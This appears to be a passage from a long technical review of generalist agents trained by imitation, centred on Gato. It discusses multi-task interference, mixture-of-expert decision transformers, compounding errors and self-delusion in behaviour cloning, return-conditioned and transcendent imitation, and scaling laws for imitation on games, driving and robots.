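*Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well one network performs as it learns more tasks. The study combined 160 simulated control tasks from Meta-World, the Control Suite and a set of walking and running tasks. Its basic model, Prompt-DT, predicts recorded actions from a short demonstration, the recent history and the total reward still to be collected.

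A version with 1.5 million weights had an average normalised score of 82 on 10 tasks, 65 on 80 and 61 on 160. Most of the decline came before 40 tasks. For mid-sized sets, the score also depended strongly on which tasks they included, because similar tasks were easier to learn together.

Making the network larger improved its scores, but the gains became negligible beyond about 20 million weights. A version with 173 million weights scored higher throughout, at 88, 76 and 72, but with 160 tasks it still did worse than the small network did with 10. This is some evidence against the view that scale alone would fix Gato, though Gato's larger networks learned from far more varied data, including images and text, and may have benefited more from the additional weights.

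Kong and colleagues attribute the decline largely to conflicting gradients. They measured the cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the combined gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the example above, it is 0.94 for Pong and −0.20 for stacking. The average similarity fell quickly as the first tasks were added and levelled off after about 40 tasks.

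That fall is weaker evidence of conflict than it appears. If N tasks had gradients of equal length, all at right angles to each other, no task would help or harm another. Each task's similarity to the combined gradient would still be 1/√N, which is 0.32 for 10 tasks and 0.08 for 160, and this curve also flattens as N grows. Some of the measured decline may occur simply because each task has less influence on a larger average.

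Their remedy, M3DT, gives groups of tasks their own weights. It adds small subnetworks, confusingly called "experts", to every layer of the transformer. For an input x, this part of the layer computes

x + F(x) + Σ wᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where F is the part that all tasks use, Eᵢ is the i-th subnetwork and the weights wᵢ come from a small router. Training has three stages. The basic transformer first learns all the tasks. It is then frozen while each subnetwork learns only its own group of tasks. Finally, the router learns how to mix the subnetworks for any given input, without a task label.

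M3DT outscored the ordinary transformers at 10, 80 and 160 tasks, and it kept improving with more subnetworks. The gain depended on training the parts in stages, which reserved the added weights for particular tasks. When Kong and colleagues trained all the parts together, the gain was marginal, and gradients conflicted more within the subnetworks than in the corresponding layers of the ordinary transformer.

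Nesterova and colleagues' multi-agent model makes it possible to separate the effect of sharing a network from the difficulty of imitation, although they did not add tasks one by one. With only 7 million weights, the model plays StarCraft battles and simulated football and steers groups of robots through grid maps. In five of the six StarCraft tasks it trained on, its win rates were two to five percentage points above the specialists', and in the sixth its win rate was two points below. In football, it won 98 per cent of full matches against easy and medium opponents, about the same as the specialists, but it won 68 per cent against hard opponents, while the specialists won 94 per cent.

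The largest shortfall was in steering robots. On random maps, the model's robots reached 1.16 goals per time step, compared with 2.16 for the teacher's. The model could not be expected to match the teacher, because the teacher is a central planner that can see the whole map, while the model chooses each robot's move from that robot's limited view.

A better comparison is MAPF-GPT, a transformer that learned only this steering task, by behaviour cloning. It scored 1.50 on random maps and 1.09 in mazes, while a version of the shared model that also used only behaviour cloning scored 1.46 and 1.00. If the models are otherwise comparable, learning the other two games lowered the scores by at most about 3 and 8 per cent, and most of the gap between the shared model and the planner does not come from sharing.

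The shared model also beat several networks each trained on only one of the three environments. This is weak evidence that sharing helps, because only the shared model's input had tags identifying players, teams and measurements.

### Whether the skills share machinery

A network might retain many skills by building them from common parts or by storing them side by side. Sourbut, admittedly playing devil's advocate, argued for something close to the second. Gato's inputs differ so much between domains that the domains are easy to tell apart. Sourbut conjectured that the network detects the domain and task early, marks them internally, and sends the input to routines it learned more or less separately, but called the separate routing the most speculative part. If Gato does work this way, it is no more general than the specialists it copied.

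Good scores don't show whether a network shares skills between tasks or stores each one separately, because these networks had plenty of room for separate copies. In *Policy Distillation*, students trained on one game each had 113,000 weights and matched their teachers on average. Ten such students would have about 1.1 million weights in total, while the network trained on ten games had 6.8 million. Fifty-one networks the size of a DQN, one for each of Gato's Atari games, would take up about 7 per cent of Gato's weights, although its Atari teachers played better than DQNs and might be harder to store.

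Reed and colleagues did a limited analysis of Gato's internal activations. They fed it 128-token stretches from 100 episodes of each of 11 tasks, averaged the activations from halfway through its layers, and plotted the results in two dimensions. Points from the same task formed clusters, and clusters from the same domain lay near each other. Points from a task Gato had never trained on, swinging up a pole on a cart, lay next to those from another Control Suite task.

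Task clusters fit the first half of Sourbut's conjecture, since they show that information about the task is present in the middle of the network. They are weak evidence about routing, because a network that used routines shared across tasks would also have to represent which task it was doing. Images of Pong would also probably form a different cluster from joint readings in almost any network.

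Rusu and colleagues had found much the same in their ten-game student, and their result is ambiguous in the same way. Activations in the last shared layer were still specific to each game, though they varied more within each game than they did in the first layer.

In M3DT, reserving weights for groups of tasks helped a good deal. It should have helped little if an ordinary transformer already sent each task to its own weights, so the result is evidence against this clean form of routing, at least in smaller models that learn from recorded behaviour. Those transformers must have been using many of the same weights for different tasks, though this sharing could reflect useful common routines or just unhelpful overlap.

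*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) provides more direct evidence of common parts in a different kind of network, the recurrent network, which updates an internal state at each step. The networks learned simple tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction and responding later. Tasks that required the same operation reused the same pattern of activity. In some of the networks, particular clusters of units produced these patterns, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that depended on it.

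This shows that one network can build several skills from common parts. It is only an analogy for Gato, because these networks learned from correct answers rather than from specialist agents, and their tasks were designed to share components. Pong and block stacking may have much less in common.

Work on language models suggests that a model may use many small rules for a single skill. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models they studied did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern in the numbers. If game-playing networks work similarly, two games might share some of these rules but not others, so sharing would be a matter of degree. This is also an analogy, since the models learned arithmetic from text.

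Sourbut proposed more direct tests on Gato itself. One is to train simple classifiers to identify the task from each layer's activations, which would show how early the task information appears and how much distortion it survives. Another is to look for directions in the activations that act as task labels. The most direct test of the routing claim would be to disable parts of the network, as Driscoll and colleagues did. If disabling the units that matter most for Pong did not impair Gato's play at Breakout, even though both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle, that would be strong evidence for separate routines.

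## Whether an imitator can surpass its teachers

A perfect copy of a specialist would score exactly as well as the specialist, but real copies make mistakes, and in a game or on a robot one mistake can lead to others. If a network playing Pong lets its paddle drift into a corner that the specialist always avoided, it has to choose its next move in a situation that none of the recordings contain. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which may take it further from anything it has learned.

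### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the specialist in a fraction ε of the situations the specialist reaches. Until its first mistake, the copy is in the same situations as the specialist. In the worst case it never recovers from that mistake and pays the full cost at every remaining step. If εₜ is the error rate at step t, the extra cost is at most

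Σ εₜ × (T − t + 1).

The error rates εₜ add up to Tε. In the worst case, all of this error falls on the first step, where it can affect all T steps, which gives a bound of Tε × T = T²ε. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the bound. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the worst case is 10 out of a possible 100, while errors spread evenly over the steps would give about 5.

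Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) noted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the loss does grow this fast in some problems. Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains the copy on situations it reaches itself. The copy plays, the specialist supplies the action it would have taken in each situation, and those pairs join the training data. A new copy then trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

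To see why this helps, imagine that the copy controls the first few steps and the specialist takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the specialist takes over immediately afterwards. Moving the handover through all T steps then adds at most uTε, where ε is now the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself.

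If u is 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If even the specialist cannot recover from a single wrong action, u can be as large as T and the bound is 10 again. The 0.1 also assumes that the copy has already reached an error rate of 0.001 in the situations its own actions lead to. DAgger's guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T.

Actor-Mimic, the eight-game Atari network of 2015, learned from situations it reached itself. On-policy distillation now applies the same idea to language models. Gato learned only from fixed recordings. Many came from agents that were still learning, so they may include some recoveries from mistakes, but no specialist corrected Gato's own play.

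Fixed recordings may be less of a handicap than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the −log π penalty that Gato and language models use. With n recorded episodes, the copy's average return falls short of the specialist's by at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. The length of the episode does not appear. If the logarithm were 20, then 16,000 episodes would keep the loss within 1 per cent of R, whether an episode lasted 100 steps or 10,000. A large transformer can represent so many policies that the formula gives no useful number for it, but the point about length remains.

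This does not contradict the older result, because an error rate of 0.001 per step is still as harmful as that result says. The proof uses the fraction of episodes in which the copy and the specialist would differ at least once. That fraction is the same whether the specialist or the copy is playing, so there is no extra penalty for the copy straying into new situations. Longer episodes also contain more information about the specialist, which makes it easier to get the whole episode right.

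The result holds if the specialist always takes the same action in the same situation, the network can represent the specialist's policy exactly, and the network uses the same weights at every step, as transformers do. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking body and the Atari game Beam Rider, longer episodes did not make the copies worse. For specialists that act partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of episodes needed can again grow with T². Gato's Atari data is closer to this case because it mixes recordings from different stages of an agent's training.

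Often the network cannot represent the specialist's policy, for instance because the specialist had extra information, as the BabyAI bot did. The network will then inevitably make some mistakes. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that it needs to interact with the environment to learn which mistakes seriously harm its performance.

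Continuous actions can make matters much worse. A network can match a button press exactly, but its torques will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the specialist is smooth and deterministic and the system itself damps out disturbances. In the paper's simulation of such a system, doing nothing or acting at random ended up closer to the specialist's path than any of the learned policies did.

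The proof applies to copies that are smooth and simple, such as a network that outputs one number per joint. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies did better on the same system and that executing actions in chunks improved them further. Diffusion heads helped here even though the specialist had only one way of doing the task, whereas roboticists usually justify them by the need to keep alternative actions separate. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also limit the error, even with plain cloning.

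### When a network takes its own actions as evidence

Even if the network predicts the specialist perfectly, a different problem remains, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. Several of Gato's makers, including Scott Reed, co-wrote the paper.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. This is correct when the expert is choosing. But if the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because it treats its own guess as the expert's informed choice.

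The correct calculation leaves the action out of the evidence. If θ is the hidden task, a the action and o what follows, the two calculations are

- for an expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- for the model's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. The outcome still counts as evidence, but the choice does not.

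Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each other arm 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a model gives each arm a 20 per cent probability of being the best, then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower its probability that arm 3 is best to about 8 per cent. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the probability instead rises to 33 per cent, because the expert's presumed choice outweighs the loss.

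In simulations of 20 pulls, two of the three runs that made this error ended up mostly pulling a wrong arm. When the model treated its pulls as its own actions, it tried more arms at first, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly pulling the best one.

The Meta-World arm makes the same error when it drifts into opening the door. Gato's demonstration prompts help to prevent this. There is little risk of it in Pong, because the screen shows which game is being played. The risk is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the specialist had information that the network lacks.

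More recordings do not solve this. Ortega and colleagues propose a method in which the model acts during training and an expert who knows the hidden task says what the expert would have done. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger becomes less useful as the copy gets better at predicting the specialist, while this method still needs the expert's corrections. Learning the right behaviour from recordings alone was an open problem when they wrote, and they thought it would require assumptions about what the expert had known.

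### Asking for a high return

So far, a copy could at best match its teacher. One way to surpass the teacher is to train the network on both good and bad play, with each episode labelled by how well it went, and then prompt it for good play. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) did this in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, published within weeks of Gato.

Lee and colleagues used data from DQN agents learning 41 Atari games. Each game had two training runs, and in each run 50 successive versions of the agent played a million steps apiece. The resulting 4.1 billion steps range from beginner to expert play. Lee and colleagues kept all of this data, whereas Gato was trained without the weaker episodes.

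Each timestep consists of 36 image patches, the return over the rest of the episode, the action and the reward. The network sees four frames at a time, or 156 tokens, and learns to predict the return, the action and the reward. Earlier decision transformers, as networks of this kind are called, needed a person to specify a target return for each game. This is awkward, because a good score in one game may be impossible in another. Here the network predicts which returns are likely from the current position, and the software shifts that prediction upwards:

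P′(R) ∝ P(R) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)),

with κ = 10, R_low = −20 and R_high = 100. Suppose the network predicts returns of 20, 60 and 100 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Return | Predicted probability | Multiplied by | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 28 | 0.7% |
| 60 | 0.3 | 786 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 89.7% |

At every step, the software draws a return from the last column, most likely 100, and the network then chooses an action that fits it. Returns that are out of reach stay improbable. If the network assigned a probability of one in a million to a return of 100 and the rest to a return of 20, the shift would still leave the probability of 100 below 0.1 per cent.

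The largest version, with 200 million weights, scored 126 per cent of human level, compared with 101 per cent for the recordings it learned from. On this scale, random play is 0 and a human player is 100. Both figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results so that a few games with extreme scores do not dominate. In Atlantis, one such game, the network scored 3.1 million points, while a plain behaviour-cloning network scored 4,238.

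That cloning network had the same design and the same data but no returns. By Lee and colleagues' count, the return-conditioned network beat it in 31 of the 41 games. (Their table of average scores shows it ahead in 35, so the count may leave out near-ties.) In tests with smaller networks, cloning improved when trained on only the best tenth of the episodes, but it still did worse than return conditioning trained on all of them. Weak play is evidently useful as training data when it is labelled with its returns. Xu and Lee (2022), in *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, call the work complementary to Gato, which covered a wider range of environments but a narrower range of skill.

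Whether the network surpassed its teachers depends on which of their play it is compared with. A figure for the whole dataset is a poor measure of the best play in it, so Lee and colleagues also compared the network's three best episodes in each game with the highest score in the recordings. The network was well ahead in a number of games, which is good evidence of improvement in those games, though the test may have been easier than the teachers' own conditions. It left out "sticky actions", a common setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous button press at random. If the teachers had to play with that setting, the difference would account for part of the gain.

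The 126 per cent figure also comes from a single training run. Five runs of a version with 40 million weights averaged 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead over the recordings. But specialists trained on one game each still scored higher overall.

### Luck, and parts of different episodes

Asking a network for a high return can lower its average return when returns depend on luck. Suppose a game offers a safe move that always earns 60 points and a gamble that earns 100 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 10. Every recorded episode with a return of 100 contains the gamble, so a network asked for 100 will gamble.

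The formula above does not prevent this. The network would predict 60 points with probability 0.5, 100 with probability 0.05 and 0 with probability 0.45. After the shift, it would gamble about 74 per cent of the time and average 23 points, whereas a plain clone would gamble half the time and average 35.

Ortega and colleagues trace this to the same mistake as self-delusion. A return of 100 in a recording is evidence that the gamble would succeed. Setting 100 as a target provides no such evidence, but the network acts as if it did. Atari games contain little randomness of this kind, particularly without sticky actions, so good results there are weak evidence about card games, markets or busy roads.

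One fix is to label each episode with its strategy's average return. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists ESPER, a method that sorts episodes into clusters and averages the returns within each. If the clusters separated gambles from safe moves, all the gambles would be labelled 10, and a network asked for a high return would choose the safe move.

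Return conditioning also has trouble combining the good parts of different episodes. Suppose one recording shows an agent that finds a key but then falls into a pit and scores 0. In another, an agent starts next to the key, takes it to a door and scores 100. The best plan from the usual starting point is to find the key as in the first episode, then take it to the door as in the second. But the steps that lead to the key all carry a return of 0, so conditioning the network on a high return does not favour them. If the network reached the key anyway, it could follow the second episode from there, since it draws a new target return at every step.

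Joining the two episodes requires estimating what the position next to the key is worth and passing that value back to the steps that led there. The network must also recognise that both episodes went through that position. Q-learning passes values back because it sets the value of an action to the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. QDT, also in the survey by Hu and colleagues, uses a learned Q-function to relabel the returns that a decision transformer trains on. In the example, the steps towards the key would then get a label near 100.

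This brings back the difficulties of Q-learning. Lee and colleagues tried an offline version, conservative Q-learning, on the recordings of all 41 games and could not get good performance. Q-learning can in principle join episodes, but this was of little use when training on many games was unstable.

### Learning from many imperfect teachers

An imitator can also beat its teachers without any information about returns, if the teachers make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-weight transformers to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each network only on games by players rated up to a certain level, and provided the games as text, without a board or the rules.

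The network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 against the chess program Stockfish, but only at low temperature. At temperature 1, a network plays each move with the probability it predicts, while near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move.

Suppose every player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of six poor moves at random. At temperature 1, the network also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near 0, it finds the best move every time, because each poor move has a probability of only 10 per cent. This works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a network at temperature 1 cannot beat its best teacher, because its expected reward is the average of its teachers' rewards.

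The vote helped most in a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players lose at chess, by playing reasonably for many moves and then blundering.

A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most players make. If 60 per cent of players fall for the same trap, a network sampled at low temperature falls for it every time. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because stronger players' moves vary less. They did find less variety in that network's training data, but could measure this only in positions that occurred often. They claim only that low-temperature sampling removes errors, and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

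Several of the same researchers later distinguished three ways a model can surpass its teachers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls them skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. The researchers tested all three with invented facts about invented people and places, so that the language models could not know the answers beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote the training text.

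Denoising works by the same majority vote. When each of 100 experts knew 20 per cent of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

Selection means following whichever expert knows the subject. It works even when the others share the same misconception, provided that experts write more about what they know. For two experts a and b, the condition is that

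E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r is how well an expert handles input x, and g is the probability that x came from that expert. In words, the better expert on a subject must also tend to be the one who supplies the data on it. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each of them knew 1 per cent of the facts.

Generalisation means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in and another might know that country's capital, while the question asks for the capital of the country where the person was born. The model knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 34 per cent of these combined questions, compared with 20 per cent for simple shortcuts. Varied phrasing raised this to 37 per cent. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60 per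 cent, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this makes the problem one of selection again, because each written step needs only one expert's knowledge.

Gato's training meets the condition for selection almost automatically, because all the Pong data comes from a Pong specialist. This makes it easy to transcend the teachers, which both papers define as achieving a higher average score than any single expert on the chosen test. If one specialist scores 100 per cent at Pong and zero at stacking blocks, and another does the reverse, each averages 50 per cent. A network that scores 65 per cent on both tasks would transcend both specialists while being worse than each at its own task. Gato's average of 65 per cent across twelve domains surpasses its teachers in this sense.

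Denoising could make a generalist better than a specialist at the specialist's own task. Most of Gato's tasks had only one teacher, so there was no majority among teachers to learn from. A single teacher's random errors can still cancel out, as Zhang and colleagues also proved, but its consistent errors will not. Generalisation across tasks would matter most for a general agent, but it was the weakest effect in these experiments, even with facts designed to fit together.

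### Learning all the tasks directly

None of these methods provides a way to discover skills that no teacher has, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge of their own framework. Reinforcement learning can discover such skills, because an agent learning by trial and error may find a strategy that none of the recordings contain. The obvious alternative to copying specialists is therefore to train one network on all the tasks with reinforcement learning.

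Training one network on ten Atari games with reinforcement learning mostly failed in 2015, but results with this approach had improved by 2022. Lee and colleagues trained one network on all 41 of their games with C51, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns. Its median score was 68 per cent of human level. They calculated a median of 70 per cent on the same games for IMPALA, an earlier multi-game system.

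The decision transformer had the higher average score in 28 of the 41 games. C51 won the other 13, some by a wide margin. It scored 1,070 against the transformer's 5 in Bank Heist, and 85,351 against 1,008 in Video Pinball. Training on the teachers' recordings therefore does not guarantee competence at every game.

The transformer and C51 learned from about the same amount of experience. C51 played for roughly 4 billion steps, and the specialists' recordings contain 4.1 billion. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer did better partly because it is hard to explore many games and learn from the results at the same time. The specialists had already done the exploring, so the transformer only had to learn from a fixed set of results. C51's shifting training targets may also have held it back.

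The comparison does not settle which approach is better in principle, because the C51 network had 10 million weights and was not a transformer, while the decision transformer had 200 million. The two approaches can also be combined. A network can first copy specialists and then improve by trial and error, using the copied skills as a starting point for exploration.

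## What improves with model size and data

The forecast that a scaled-up Gato would become a useful general-purpose agent draws on evidence that language models predict better when they are larger and trained on more data. Since 2022, researchers have measured whether imitation improves in the same way, and whether better predictions lead to better play.

### What a scaling law states

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of networks of different sizes. For a network with N weights, it usually has the form

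L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α.

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the network became, for example because the demonstrator acts partly at random. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows. If α is 0.3, a network with ten times as many weights has about half the reducible loss, because 10^0.3 is about 2. If L∞ is 1.0 and a network's loss is 1.4, a network ten times larger would reach about 1.2, and one a hundred times larger about 1.1. The same formula works for the amount of data, with D in place of N.

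*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found an exponent of 0.30 for language-model agents with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, though these agents learned by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best-known exponents for ordinary language models are much smaller, about 0.076 for size and 0.095 for data. But these come from a version of the law with no L∞, so they describe the whole loss, which falls by 16 per cent when the number of weights grows tenfold. *Physical AI* warns that an exponent depends on how researchers measured it as well as on the kind of model.

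A lower prediction loss does not guarantee a higher score, because the loss is averaged over all recorded moments and many of them hardly affect the score. In Pong, a network could lower its loss by better predicting how the specialist moves its paddle while the ball is at the far end, without winning more points. Prediction loss, scores on training tasks and success on new tasks are separate quantities, and most studies of scale measure only one or two of them.

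### The first comparisons of size

Reed and colleagues trained three versions of Gato, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and tracked the average expert-normalised score across all control domains. The larger networks scored higher after the same number of training tokens. Reed and colleagues called this a scaling-law analysis but did not fit a law. Three sizes could hardly have tested one, because the formula above has three unknowns and can pass exactly through almost any three points that rise and flatten. The sizes also span only a factor of 15, while some trends in language models span a factor of more than ten million.

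Training takes roughly 6ND operations for N weights and D tokens, so the largest network, trained on the same number of tokens as the smallest, used about 15 times as much computation. The comparison doesn't show how well the smallest network would have done with 15 times as much training.

Size also helped when the researchers fine-tuned the networks to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes in simulation. The smallest network did clearly worse than the others. In general, the larger networks needed fewer episodes, though the middle one overfitted when it had only one to learn from. This is evidence from only one new task, which closely resembles the training data.

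Lee and colleagues trained decision transformers on good and bad play labelled with its return. As the models grew from 10 to 40 to 200 million weights, their scores rose steadily on the 41 training games and, after fine-tuning, on five new ones. The other methods levelled off or improved much more slowly. Plain cloning copies good and bad play alike, so its result is unsurprising. These trends again come from three model sizes, mostly with one training run each.

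Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions from recordings, did not improve on the training games as its networks grew from about 5 to 120 million weights. After fine-tuning on new games, the larger networks did much worse than the smaller ones. A few months later, *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) reported that its own version of Q-learning did improve with network size on 40 Atari games. Its networks beat imitation networks of 200 million weights, even with half as many weights. The earlier failure therefore reflects one way of doing Q-learning and is weak evidence that imitation scales better in general.

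### Laws fitted to imitation

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, were among the first to fit scaling laws to agents trained by imitation to play games. For each of several fixed amounts of computation, they trained small networks on more data and large networks on less, then recorded which size did best, to see how the best size grows with computation. They trained networks of 1,000 to 5 million weights on eight Atari games, and transformers of 200,000 to 200 million weights on NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels.

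In NetHack, the size with the lowest loss grew in proportion to C^0.61, where C is the computation, and the best amount of data grew in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore use about four times as many weights and two and a half times as much data. (These exponents describe how to divide computation between size and data, whereas α describes how fast the loss falls.)

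In every game, scores rose smoothly as the loss fell, which supports using the loss as a guide. But for 40 billion recorded steps of NetHack, the scaling law for loss gave a best model size of 138 million weights, while the one for scores gave 32 million.

Tuyls and colleagues then trained networks beyond the range they had fitted. The loss matched the prediction almost exactly, and scores were slightly higher than predicted. Their best network scored 7,784, while the previous best for a network trained only on recordings was 4,504. AutoAscend, the hand-written program the networks imitated, averaged 17,274, and the fitted curve for score levels off well below that. One possible reason is that AutoAscend keeps track of much of the game's history. The networks' loss improved considerably as they were given more past steps, up to about 4,096.

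In Atari, scaling up the imitators raised their scores to the expert's level in every game but Space Invaders. It did not raise them past the expert, and the fitted curves level off at the expert's average score. Each network learned a single game from a single expert, so the scaling laws do not show how a generalist's scores would grow with scale.

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) used 8.6 years of recorded human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. It compared a design that split each image into 540 tokens with one that compressed each image into a single vector, and found that the best model size depends heavily on how images enter the network.

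With 540 tokens per image, the best model size grew as C^0.32, where C is the training computation, so ten times the computation calls for about twice as many weights and nearly five times as much data. With one vector per image, the exponent was 0.66, which nearly reverses those proportions. Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of computation per action. The first design processes 556 tokens to predict one action, including 16 for the action itself, so a transformer with a million weights performs about 1.1 billion operations per action, compared with 2 million in the second design. A small network can therefore represent more complicated behaviour in the first design, and it keeps improving for longer as data is added.

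The contrast between the two designs is less certain than it looks because their exponents come from different fitting methods. The token networks with more than 2 million weights were still improving when training ended, so the researchers had to infer the best sizes from a formula. This method gives an exponent of 0.32 for the token design and 0.47 for the other. The 0.32 also fits poorly with the best sizes reported for the token design, 2 million weights at 10^18 operations and 11 million at 10^19, which imply an exponent of about 0.74.

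Neither exponent applies directly to Gato, which uses a few dozen tokens for an Atari step. Pearce and colleagues also measured only the loss on *Bleeding Edge*. To justify relying on loss, they reanalysed the results of Tuyls and colleagues and found a correlation stronger than −0.94 between loss and score in each game. They limit the argument to networks that never train on the same data twice, since repeated data can lead to overfitting. The reanalysed games were also simpler than *Bleeding Edge*, and their experts were skilled and consistent.

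### Cloning people who play many games

The company Elefant AI tested size and data together on recordings of more than 40 games, including *DOOM*, *Fortnite* and *Minecraft*. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained transformers of 150 million to 1.2 billion weights on between 6 and 100 per cent of about 7,000 hours of play. For the largest network, they fitted

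L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336,

where D is the number of video frames. Ten times the data lowers the reducible loss by about 42 per cent. Most of the loss is irreducible, however. Going from 30 million to 500 million frames halves the reducible part, but by this formula the total falls only from about 1.146 to 1.129.

In actual play, the researchers compared only networks of different sizes, all trained on all the data. The first two scores in the table below come from simple test games in the paper's first version, with three runs per network. The last column averages the published scores from 18 runs of *DOOM* and *Quake*, in which people counted faults such as walking into walls and missing targets.

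| Weights | Seconds per lap, racing game | Hits made minus hits taken, shooting game | Faults per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 42 | 24 | 6.7 |
| 300 million | 37 | 21 | 6.4 |
| 600 million | 44 | 28 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 37 | 37 | 4.2 |

Larger networks generally played better, though the racing times show no clear trend and single runs varied widely. All of these games were in the training data, so the table provides no evidence about new games.

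A known weakness of cloning is that a network can learn to rely on the wrong cues. A network that copies a driver may learn to brake when the brake light is on, because the two go together in the recordings. A game-playing network can learn to repeat the previous key press regardless of what is on the screen. To measure how much networks rely on the screen, Yue and colleagues replaced about half of the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and recorded how much the networks' predictions changed. The predictions changed more for larger networks and for those trained on more data, except when data was very scarce.

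This shows that scale made the networks rely more on their visual input. Calling this "causal reasoning" overstates the result, since a network may rely on the wrong part of the image. The measure also kept rising after networks had started to overfit.

Their early networks also did well on recordings and badly in live games. This was partly because they had trained on compressed video but played from uncompressed frames, and because two pieces of software resized the images slightly differently. Nobody could have detected this problem from the loss on recorded video.

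Results for driving and robots are also mixed. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), cloned drivers improved with more data but approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes, while drivers trained by reinforcement learning on at most 10,000 scenes had far fewer collisions. In a larger study listed in *Physical AI*, with 500,000 hours of driving, both the loss and simulated driving kept improving. For a simulated robot arm, *WorldToken* (2026) found that the scaling exponent for data rose from 0.15 in its smallest model to about 0.21 in larger ones, so larger models made better use of extra demonstrations. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured success directly and found that, on three manipulation tasks, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations.

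### Where the data comes from

Reed and colleagues needed an environment, a reward and usually a trained specialist for each task they added to Gato, whereas a language model's developer can add a subject by collecting more web pages. The specialists for the 51 standard Atari games needed 200 million steps of practice per game, or about 10 billion in total, before the shared network could learn from them.

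Recording more of an old task is much easier than adding a new one. Tuyls and colleagues expanded their NetHack data from 3 billion to 55 billion steps by letting the AutoAscend bot play on, which is practical because the game runs fast and the bot costs little to run. They point out that data would become the bottleneck with a slow simulator or a human expert. Their scaling law describes the effect of more episodes from one teacher playing one game. A general agent probably needs a greater variety of tasks, which are harder to collect data for, and adding tasks can also lower the scores on old ones through interference.

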